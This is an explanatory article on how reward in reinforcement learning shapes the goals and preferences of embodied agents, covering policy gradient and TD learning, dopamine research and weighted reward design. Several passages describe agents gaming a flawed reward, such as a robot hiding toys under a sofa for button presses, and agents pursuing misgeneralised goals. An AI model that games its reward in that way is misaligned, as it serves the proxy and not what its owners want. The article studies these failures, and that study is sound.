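# How reward shapes the goals and preferences of embodied agents

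## What are an agent's goals, and what does reward have to do with them?

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, in an environment that its actions change. Examples include a robot arm in a warehouse and a video-game character that finds its own way around a simulated world. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries things, a number called the reward scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. After enough training, the agent reliably does some things when it could do others, and people start to describe it as having goals. The word "goals" covers several different things, which can differ within a single agent.

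### Observation, action, reward

Suppose a household robot has a camera, wheels and an arm, and can either fetch a ball or tidy the room by putting toys and books into a box. Its owner holds a remote control with one button, and each press sends a reward of 1 to the robot's learning algorithm. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about what reward does to a trained agent, uses a similar example, in which a person presses a button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin.

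At each time step *t*, the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and takes an action, such as a set of voltages for its motors. The world changes a little, and at the next step the robot receives a new observation and a reward, which is zero unless the owner has just pressed the button.

The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Researchers write it as π(*a*|*s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

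In the formal theory, the agent is only part of the robot. By convention the agent ends where its complete control ends, so the motors and the gripper belong to the environment, because the policy can send a voltage to a wheel but cannot guarantee that the wheel turns. The reward also belongs to the environment, even if a chip inside the robot computes it, because the theory assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the reward at will. Whether that assumption holds for a physical robot depends partly on its surroundings, such as whether its arm can reach a button that controls the reward.

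### Return and value

A single reward says little about a job that takes many steps. Learning algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

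The choice of γ can decide which job the robot learns to do, even when the owner's button presses stay the same. Suppose the owner presses the button once for a fetched ball and three times for a tidy room. Fetching takes 5 steps, tidying takes 20, and the session ends after whichever job the robot completes. With γ = 0.9, fetching has the higher return: 0.9⁴ × 1, or about 0.66, against 0.9¹⁹ × 3, or about 0.41, for tidying. With γ = 0.99, tidying has the higher return, at about 2.48 against 0.96 for fetching.

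The value function gives the return to be expected from a situation, provided the agent goes on acting according to a particular policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

In practice the agent has only a learned estimate of this quantity. Value differs from reward as a promising chess position differs from a win. Halfway through tidying, the robot has received no reward, but if it will reliably finish, the value of its situation has risen from 2.48 to 2.74 (with γ = 0.99) because the three presses are now only ten steps away. If its policy is to wander off at this point, the same half-tidied room has a much lower value.

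### Three things called a goal

The intended goal is what the owner wants, which here is a tidy room with nothing broken and no cat run over. The specified goal is whatever the reward function encodes or, in a system that works from an explicit list of goals with a number attached to each, whatever the list encodes. For this robot, the specified goal is button presses. The learned goal is what the trained robot actually pursues, as its choices in new situations show.

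Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a very similar distinction with a robot that has to move a mug. The "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug in good time without breaking it or anything else. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps one that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness. The "revealed specification" is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use, which is a broader notion than a learned goal. If the robot drops the mug because its gripper slips, the drop is part of its observed behaviour, but it would be odd to say that breaking the mug was its goal.

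Any two of these goals can differ. For example, the intended goal differs from the specified goal when the owner wants a tidy room but presses the button if the floor looks clear from the sofa. A robot that shoves every toy under the sofa earns the same three presses as one that fills the toy box. Rudner and Toner attribute this kind of gap to designers having to write down an objective, which is almost always a simplified proxy for what they want.

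Now suppose the presses are exactly right, one whenever the ball comes back and none otherwise, but the ball is red in every training session. On the first day with a blue ball, the robot drives past it and returns with a red sock. The specified goal was correct, but the robot learned a different one. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, describes the same possibility with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red in training. Its trainers then freeze the policy and move the agent to mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might still find the exits, it might lose its competence and walk into walls, or it might skilfully find the red objects in maze after maze. An agent that goes to doors and one that goes to red things would have received the same reward in training, so the difference between their goals must lie in their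 policies. Something like this has happened in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin that always lay there.

The learned goal can differ from the intended one even when the reward ranks the tasks as the owner does. The owner above cares more about tidying than fetching, and presses the button three times for tidying and once for fetching. With γ = 0.9, a robot that learns to maximise its return will still fetch. A robot can also learn the intended goal from a flawed reward. If it never happened to push a toy under the sofa during training, it may learn to fill the toy box, as the owner wanted, even though the shortcut would also have been rewarded. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward was right.

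Even a careful designer cannot express every goal as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to what those conditions exclude. No assignment of numbers can represent two outcomes that are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, or two values that do not trade against each other at any rate. For example, an owner may hold that no number of games of fetch could make up for an injured cat. But if the injury has a finite penalty, however large, one more fetched ball will outweigh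 a small enough risk of injury. This may be tolerable in a household robot, but it means that writing a reward function commits the designer to exchange rates that the intended goal may not contain.

### Reward acts through training

A trained policy maps a robot's observations to actions, and the reward is usually not one of its inputs. So it is misleading to describe the robot as trying to maximise its reward when it acts. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning agents this way, but the description fits the problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

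*Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a sequence in which the agent acts through a number of episodes, a reward function rates its actions, and the algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the highly rated actions more likely next time. *Utility ≠ Reward* likewise explains that the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which only adjusts the policy between decisions. If the owner takes the batteries out of the remote once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the robot will choose between the ball and the toy box with exactly the same probabilities as before, given the same camera image.

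*Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares training with reward to breeding dogs. A trainer tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. After some generations there are dogs that sit on command. The trainer uses no biscuits, unlike in the usual analogy, where a dog sits because it likes them. The breeding analogy is right that reward selects behaviour, but it exaggerates in one respect, because training typically adjusts one network many times instead of picking survivors from a group.

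"Usually" is needed here because a designer can feed the latest reward to the policy as an extra input, as a reader notes in a comment on the same essay, though common methods do not. The robot's camera may also pick up the owner's thumb moving towards the button, which is an ordinary observation that happens to accompany reward. Some agents plan ahead with a learned model of their environment, and if that model predicts reward, an estimate of reward does enter the decision. And if the robot keeps learning after the batteries come out, its habits may change.

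So training an agent on an objective does not show that the agent pursues that objective, or any objective at all. *Utility ≠ Reward* gives the example of bottle caps, which pursue nothing even though engineers have optimised them thoroughly. It also gives the example of humans, whom evolution selected for replication but who mostly care about families, legacies and other things that only resemble it. Whether training can also produce an agent that does pursue reward is disputed, and the mechanics of the training loop do not settle the question.

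### Preference as choice

If neither the owner's wishes nor the reward function reveals what the robot prefers, we can give it a choice and watch what it does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines preference this way for agents that navigate small simulated mazes. The researchers put two objects in a maze, run 100 episodes for each pair, and record how often the agent reaches each object first. They also record how often it reaches neither within 200 steps, because an agent that wanders aimlessly has not expressed a preference. Similarly, if the household robot plays fetch every evening but its gripper cannot hold a book, we can't conclude that it prefers fetch to tidying.

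Choices are rarely unanimous, so a useful definition has to allow for probabilities. Give each option a score *s*. The probability of choosing A over B is then the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose fetching has a score of 1.5 and tidying a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so on evenings when the robot could do either, it fetches with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73% of the time, and tidies the rest. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores summarise what the robot does after training and are distinct from rewards, so giving three presses for one task and one for the other doesn't guarantee a matching difference in scores.

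The formula is older than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, presents it as the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength *p* and item A beats item B with probability *p*_A/(*p*_A + *p*_B). Writing each strength as *e* to the power of a score gives the logistic form above. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applies the rule to people's choices between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and likens it to chess's Elo ratings, where the gap in points predicts who wins. Brown and Young apply the rule to the agent's own choices instead of those of human judges.

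Scores constrain behaviour, and an agent's choices may not fit any set of them. Suppose the robot has a third option, driving to the charger, and it picks fetching over tidying 73% of the time and tidying over charging 73% of the time. Each of these score differences is 1, so fetching should score 2 more than charging, and the robot should pick it over charging 88% of the time. If the robot usually picks charging over fetching instead, its preferences form a cycle and no scores can fit them. Brown and Young call choices that do fit "Boltzmann-rational". For such choices, 24 scores are enough to predict how often the agent picks each object in all 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects in their tests.

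This definition doesn't require the robot to feel anything or to have an inner representation of the goal of fetching the ball. A simple reflex towards round objects could produce the same 73%. The philosopher Daniel Dennett embraces this in his "intentional stance". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his view as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, only better and worse ways of modelling it as if it had beliefs and desires. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be considered objective. They also ask how to distinguish an agent directed at one goal from an agent directed at a more detailed version of it. For example, "fetch the ball" and "fetch the ball to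 whoever is on the sofa" predict the same choices as long as everyone in the room is on the sofa.

More tests narrow the possibilities, but may not leave only one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal: the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments at will, and the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to every new environment. A robot that sometimes drops the ball violates the optimality assumption. *Utility ≠ Reward* favours looking inside the network for the algorithm that produces the choices, but acknowledges that nobody yet had a precise account of what an internal goal is. Even without such an account, choice probabilities can show that the robot reliably goes for the ball,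 and under what conditions, but they don't establish what inside the robot, if anything, represents the ball.

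## How does reward turn into a preference for an activity?

Learning algorithms build preferences in two main ways. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each activity. Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward to expect from each situation, and the agent then favours actions that lead to situations with high estimates. Many robots and game characters use both methods at once.

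### Two activities and one update rule

Suppose the household robot either plays a round of fetch or tidies the room each evening, and gets its reward as soon as it finishes. The owner has replaced the button with a dial, and gives 0.6 for fetch and 1.0 for tidying. Researchers call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Tidying always brings more reward, so a well-trained robot should end up tidying.

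The robot stores a score *H* for each activity and chooses with the softmax rule, which turns any list of scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{H(b)}}$$

With two activities, this is the logistic rule that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices, except that here the scores are stored inside the robot and training changes them. Both scores start at 0, so at first the robot picks each activity half the time.

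After each round, the algorithm changes the scores as follows, where *A* is the activity the robot has just done and *R* is the reward:

$$H(A) \leftarrow H(A) + \alpha\,(R - b)\,(1 - \pi(A))$$

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) - \alpha\,(R - b)\,\pi(a) \quad \text{for every other activity } a$$

The step size α sets how far one round can move the scores. The baseline *b* is a reference level that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Here, α is 1 and *b* is 0.

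On the first evening the robot happens to play fetch. The score for fetch rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the score for tidying falls by 0.3. The resulting difference of 0.6 raises the probability of fetch from 50% to 65%. If the robot plays fetch again on the second evening, the probability rises to 74%. Any positive reward makes the activity that preceded it more likely, so the robot comes to favor fetch even though it is the worse activity. The robot has never tidied, so the update doesn't compare the 0.6 it received with the 1.0 it could have received for tidying.

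About a third of robots trained this way will fetch on both of the first two evenings. Another robot with the same owner and algorithm might tidy on both, and would then tidy 82% of the time. The two robots would seem to have opposite preferences, but the difference would be due only to chance.

A baseline removes much of this luck. If *b* is 0.8, the robot's average reward while it splits its evenings equally, a first round of fetch counts as 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the probability of fetch falls to 45%. A first round of tidying counts as +0.2, which also lowers the probability of fetch to 45%. Designers rarely know the right baseline in advance, so they often use the running average of past rewards. A robot that has only ever fetched then has a baseline of 0.6, so further rounds of fetch don't change its scores.

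The baseline has no effect on the average direction of learning. Averaged over what the robot might do on a given evening, the gap between the two scores changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H_{\text{fetch}} - H_{\text{tidy}})\right] = 2\alpha\,\pi_{\text{fetch}}\,\pi_{\text{tidy}}\,(R_{\text{fetch}} - R_{\text{tidy}})$$

and *b* has cancelled out. At the start this comes to −0.2 with or without a baseline. Without one, the −0.2 is the average of a jump of 0.6 towards fetch and a jump of 1.0 towards tidying. With a baseline of 0.8, the gap moves by exactly 0.2 towards tidying whichever activity the robot tries.

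The formula also shows that the final preference will not be proportional to the rewards. As long as tidying has the higher reward, the average change favours tidying, and the probability of fetch heads towards zero. A robot that gets 0.6 for fetch and 1.0 for tidying therefore won't settle on fetching three evenings in eight. If the reward for fetch were 0.99, the probability of fetch would still head towards zero, but 40 times more slowly. An owner who wants mostly tidying with an occasional game of fetch can't get it from this algorithm by setting the rewards in those proportions.

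### Can early luck last?

The product π_fetch × π_tidy in the formula makes learning slow once the robot almost always chooses the same activity. At even odds, the gap closes by 0.2 per evening on average. If the robot already fetches 99% of the time, the gap closes by about 0.008, some 25 times more slowly, because the robot rarely tidies. When it does tidy, the correction is large. Without a baseline, one evening of tidying after two lucky rounds of fetch lowers the probability of fetching from 74% to 39%. At 99%, an evening of tidying lowers it only to 93%, and the robot tidies on average once in a hundred evenings.

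In theory, the robot in this example always recovers. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the update above, without a baseline and with any constant step size, converges to the best option with probability 1. Earlier proofs needed a small step size chosen for each problem. But the guarantee applies in the limit of endless training, to a policy with a separate score for each option. A neural network shares its parameters between activities, so practising one can change the probability of another. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a simple form of this sharing, and its proof needs assumptions about how the options' features relate to each other.

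A policy that starts with a strong preference for a bad option may keep it throughout a realistic amount of training. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes experiments with three options in which the policy began almost certain of its choice. With the usual update, the policy learned nothing over the whole run. With a modified update, it learned good behaviour, but only when the rewards included some random noise, which makes the policy's scores for the options drift until it starts trying others.

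Some algorithms can also settle permanently on a worse option. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyses natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update so that learning does not slow as the policy becomes certain. In its example, an agent chooses between two options whose rewards are always 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the option with reward 0 scores 0 − (−1) = +1, so each time the agent tries that option, the agent becomes more likely to try it again. The paper proves that the agent can converge on that option, and calls baselines with this effect "committal". The fetching robot had a milder form of this problem, since a baseline of 0 makes every round of fetch count as a success.

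The usual remedy is to make the robot explore. If it picks at random on one evening in ten, it will tidy on at least one evening in twenty on average, however strongly it prefers fetch. A designer can easily spare these random choices in a simulator, where the robot can train for millions of rounds. A physical robot gets far fewer rounds, and when its training stops, it keeps whatever preference it has reached.

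### Learning what to expect

The update above works well when the reward follows straight after the choice. But if tidying takes 20 steps and the reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which of the steps deserve credit. Temporal-difference learning, usually shortened to TD learning, deals with this by letting the agent learn from changes in its own expectations. When the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* and receives reward *r*, the algorithm computes an error δ and adjusts its estimate of the value of *s*:

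$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The agent can compute the error before the task ends by using the estimated value of the next situation in place of all the reward still to come.

Suppose a bell always rings just before the owner gives the robot a reward of 1. The learning rate α is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and no further reward follows. The bell's value starts at 0, so the first error is 1 and the value rises to 0.5. The next error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75, and after a third round it is 0.875. If the hall light always comes on just before the bell, the light gains value too, because the bell that follows it has value, even though no reward directly follows the light.

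| Round | Error when the reward arrives | Value of the bell afterwards | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.6875 |

The light gains value later than the bell because the agent can only learn the light's value from value the bell has already acquired. Value therefore spreads backwards from the reward to the cue before it, and then to the cue before that.

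A cue that has gained value can then train new behaviour. Many algorithms replace *R* − *b* with the TD error in the policy gradient update, so an action is strengthened when it raises the agent's expectations. Suppose that after the third round the owner goes out, and the robot finds a floor pad that rings the bell. The robot is equally likely to press the pad or leave it alone, and expects no reward from either. One press moves it from a state with a value of 0 to one with a value of 0.875. With a step size of 1, this raises the probability of pressing from 50% to 71%, even though the press brought no reward. Psychologists call a cue like this bell a conditioned reinforcer.

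Activities can become conditioned reinforcers too. A robot rewarded for a tidy room will learn to assign a high value to holding a toy in its gripper, because this usually happens a few steps before the reward. Picking up a toy then produces a positive prediction error by itself, and an observer might well conclude that the robot likes picking up toys.

In TD learning, this acquired value lasts only as long as the cue predicts reward. When the bell rings in the empty house and no reward follows, the error is −0.875 and the bell's value drops by half, to about 0.44. Each further unrewarded ring halves it again. The robot also has a reason to let go of the toy, since a toy in the box is closer to the reward than a toy in the gripper. So TD learning explains how an agent comes to value the steps on the way to a reward, but it does not predict that the agent will get stuck on one of them.

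### Dopamine and the prediction error

Animals seem to learn from something like this error. The best-known evidence comes from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine into regions involved in motivation and action. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings from single neurons in monkeys with the TD algorithm. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst when the light came on instead, and the juice no longer caused one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have come, even though this was more than a second after the light and no other signal marked the moment.

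These three patterns match the bell example: a positive error for an unexpected reward, no error for a predicted one and a negative error for a missing one. The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food, and experimenters then present the light together with a sound before the food. Because the light already fully predicts the food, there is no error, and the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. To become a conditioned reinforcer, a cue must therefore add some information as well as being paired with reward.

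Other evidence links dopamine to preference more directly. Schultz and colleagues cite experiments in which rats press a bar to stimulate their own brains electrically. Pathways associated with dopamine neurons are among the most effective sites for the electrode, and the rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenged this account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that an animal learns by looking back when a reward arrives, checking its memory for cues that have come before rewards more often than chance would explain. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. ANCCR makes the same predictions as TD learning for many classic experiments, so they designed eleven tests in mice to distinguish the two.

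In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. TD learning predicts that the first drops should cause the largest response, because the mice do not yet expect them. In another test, mice learned that a tone came 3 seconds before sugar water, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. TD learning predicts that this response should weaken, because the reward now comes later.

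Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, then reported a conflicting result. Mice first learned that water followed an odour 75% of the time. One group then received extra, unannounced water between trials, while another received the same extra water after a different odour. Licking in response to the original odour fell only in the group with unannounced water, and the dopamine response fell much more in that group. Looking back from the water to what preceded it can't explain this difference, because half of the rewards followed the original odour in both groups. TD learning can explain it if the gaps between trials also have a value. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so the odour is less of an improvement on it.

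The success of TD learning here depends on how the modeller divides the experiment into situations. Qian and colleagues found that the model failed if it assigned no value to the gaps or assumed that the mouse times everything perfectly. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents the results as reaffirming the prediction-error theory. But a theory is harder to refute if its fit depends on choosing the right situations, and nobody can directly observe how a mouse divides up its world.

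The effect of the time between rewards on learning is a different problem for standard TD models. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice on a tone followed by sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 pairings to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about 9, so the total training time was much the same. In the TD formula, every pairing moves the estimate by a fraction α of the error, and nothing ties α to the time between rewards. A designer could make α depend on that interval, but standard TD models give no reason to expect that waiting ten times as long would cut the number of pairings needed to about a tenth.

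The two theories also disagree about how to undo a learned preference. In TD learning, a cue loses its value when it occurs without the reward, whereas in ANCCR the stored link weakens when the reward occurs without the cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the laboratory that proposed ANCCR, tested this in mice that had learned to link a tone with a reward. Mice that then heard the tone without the reward stopped licking, but started again within a few trials once the reward came back. Other mice also received rewards after a different tone while the original tone went unrewarded. They relearned the original tone as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards that followed the different tone, the old link survived.

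The dispute was still open in mid-2026. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on a mouse study from the laboratory of Naoshige Uchida, one of the researchers behind the odour experiment. Even in untrained mice, stimulating one type of neuron in the striatum, an area that receives dopamine, caused a burst in dopamine neurons followed by a delayed dip, roughly equivalent to subtracting the previous expectation from the current one. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the finding doesn't entirely rule out his model, and Uchida said he does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors or even on dopamine. The prediction error still describes much of what dopamine neurons do, but the newer results make it hard to treat the error as a complete theory of how animals learn from reward. The dispute doesn't change how a robot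 running TD learning works, because its engineers wrote the rule, but it matters when someone uses animals as evidence about how long a robot's acquired preferences will last.

### The raccoon that kept its coins

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described acquired behaviour that neither update rule would predict, long before the dopamine recordings. The Brelands ran a business that trained animals for shows, shop displays and television, and by then they had used food rewards to train more than 6,000 animals from 38 species.

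Trainers tried to teach one raccoon to drop coins into a metal box. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin, but had trouble letting go once the trainers introduced the box. It rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it in. When the task required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time although it earned no food, and the trainers gave up on the display.

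Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins that they had to carry to a "piggy bank". At first they carried the coins quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began dropping the coins, rooting at them with its snout and tossing them into the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and one was so slow that it didn't get enough to eat during the day. The trainers suspected a lack of appetite, but making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

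Breland and Breland described trained behaviour sliding towards whatever the species naturally does to get food, which they called "instinctive drift". Raccoons, for example, rub and wash food, and pigs root for it. The Brelands concluded that an animal is not a blank slate, and that some actions are much easier to link to a given reward than others.

Conditioned reinforcement is part of the explanation. JoVE's *Instinctive drift*, an educational summary of the case, describes the coins as having become a substitute for food, which the raccoon then treated like food. But acquired value is not enough to explain this, because a coin in the box was closer to a meal than a coin in the paw, and an animal guided only by TD values would have dropped it. The coin must also have triggered food-handling behaviour directly, whether or not that behaviour led to reward. Schultz and colleagues allow for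 this kind of effect when they note that a cue paired with reward comes to elicit approach as well as prediction.

The paper is weak evidence about how often this happens. The Brelands picked their examples from their failures and ran no controlled comparisons, though they mention that about 20% of chickens in a similar task began dragging toy capsules into their cage instead of pecking them out to the customer. The paper is better evidence that such drift can occur, since the animals had already mastered the task and lost food by abandoning it. A robot has no instinct for washing food, but it may start with built-in reflexes or a network that has already learned other movements. Its designers therefore can't assume that all actions are equally easy to train, or that a trained behaviour will last if learning continues.

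### Reward as evidence about value

Both update rules and the Brelands' conditioning rely on an agent's experience of reward to shape its preferences. People often seem to change what they want in other ways, such as by reading. In *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change*, Schonberg and Katz argue that human preferences can shift without external reinforcement, and suggest that selective attention is part of the mechanism.

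In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, starts from a conflict between two roles that reinforcement learning gives to reward. Reward is the signal that updates the agent, and it is also what an ideal agent tries to maximise. One number can fill both roles in a robot, but it is hard to find anything that does so in people.

If reward consists of innate signals from things such as food, sex and pain, it suits the first job well. But then scientific work and love of one's children would only be roundabout ways of obtaining those signals. Reward could instead come from achieving goals a person has acquired. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield develop such a view, in which animals track both their current and their desired internal states. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues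 (2014) go further, proposing that once a goal is active, each step towards it releases dopamine and reinforces the actions that produced it. They use this to explain why people play solitaire for hours. Stacking the next card is rewarding because the player has adopted the goal of finishing the game, even though the finished game is worth nothing.

Proponents of the goal-based view have to explain where new goals come from. De Font-Reaulx argues that if people learn new goals, that learning must already have an aim, but goals were supposed to provide the aim. He proposes instead that the mind tries to estimate and pursue a quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it, much as retinal signals are evidence about an object's distance. Basic value need not correspond to anything in the world. A man who devotes his life to holiness can be understood as pursuing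 holiness even if no such property exists.

In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value of every outcome. The agent holds a probability for each possible θ given its history *h*, and its estimate of a situation's value is the average over those possibilities:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\, V^{*}_{\theta}(s)$$

Rewards change the probabilities, and any other relevant information can too. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that eating the doughnut is worth +1 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −1. Her estimate of its value is then 0.6. If she is four times as likely to see such a label on a doughnut worth −1 as on one worth +1, reading it makes the two values equally likely and lowers her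 estimate to 0 before she has tasted the doughnut or received any reward signal.

Ordinary TD learning still has a place in this theory. Its update converges on the correct estimates if reward signals are right on average about basic value, but not if they are systematically wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person for whom healthy eating is what matters but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

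The doughnut case does not show which theory is right, because a more familiar kind of agent, one that plans with a model of the world, could behave the same way. It might read the label, predict that it will feel ill or gain weight, and expect less total reward, without any change in what it ultimately wants. Distinguishing the two theories would require a case in which information changes what someone wants without changing any reward they expect to feel. The talk includes arguments for its view but no experiment of that kind.

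The household robot has neither option. It learns only from a policy gradient or a TD estimate, so a note on the toy box saying that the owner now cares more about fetch would be just another pattern in its camera image. Its preference would change only if earlier rewards had trained it to respond to such notes, or once the owner began to turn the dial differently.

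## How do several weighted goals settle into one pattern of behaviour?

So far the household robot has learned from a single number, set by a button or a dial. Designers usually want several things at once, and the common way to combine them is a weighted sum. Each goal *i* has a score *g*ᵢ for how well an activity serves it, and a weight *w*ᵢ for how much the goal counts:

$$R = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

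Some cognitive architectures, such as OpenCog, also use explicitly weighted goals. The learning algorithm receives only the total, *R*, and the weights are just one of several things that determine which activity has the highest total. The weights therefore can't be read as the agent's preferences. For example, a robot with a weight of 0.7 on pleasing its owner and 0.3 on novelty won't necessarily spend about 70% of its time pleasing its owner.

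### Reward per job and reward per minute

Suppose the robot has those two weights, and its two activities score as follows:

| Activity | Time | Pleasing the owner | Novelty | Weighted reward | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 1 minute | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Tidying | 5 minutes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.152 |

If the robot does one activity each evening and then switches off, tidying earns more than twice as much as fetch, and the robot learns to tidy. If it can start again as soon as it finishes, fetch earns twice as much as tidying in the same time, and the robot learns to play fetch. It won't even tidy once first, because an hour of fetch earns 18.6, whereas tidying once and playing fetch for the other 55 minutes earns 17.81.

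If the owner blamed the messy room on the novelty weight and set it to zero, the robot would still play fetch, because fetch would earn 0.28 per minute against 0.14 for tidying. No pair of positive weights would make it tidy instead, since a minute of fetch scores higher than a minute of tidying on both goals. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.99 was enough to give tidying the higher return when the session ended after one job, but when the robot can start again, repeated fetch has the higher return at every γ.

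The owner has to change the scores or the rules of the session instead. Five rounds of fetch earn 1.55, so tidying would have to earn more than that, or the owner could stop rewarding fetch after the third round.

Weights do matter when activities serve different goals. Suppose the robot can also explore the garden, which scores 0.1 per minute for pleasing the owner and 0.5 for novelty. With weights of 0.7 on pleasing the owner and 0.3 on novelty, exploring earns 0.22 per minute and fetch still earns more. With equal weights, exploring earns 0.30 and fetch 0.25. The two activities earn the same when the weight on pleasing the owner is 4/7, or about 0.57. The robot learns to fetch above this value and to explore below it, because training pushes the probability of the less rewarding activity towards zero. A weight of 0.6 therefore produces the same final behaviour as 0.9, while 0.55 produces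 very different behaviour.

The effect of each weight also depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If an engineer measures novelty from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and leaves its weight at 0.3, exploring earns 1.57 per minute and fetch earns 0.58. The robot now spends its time in the garden, although pleasing the owner still has the larger weight.

### How experts design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that people trained in reinforcement learning often overlook how rewards add up. The researchers gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each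 of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

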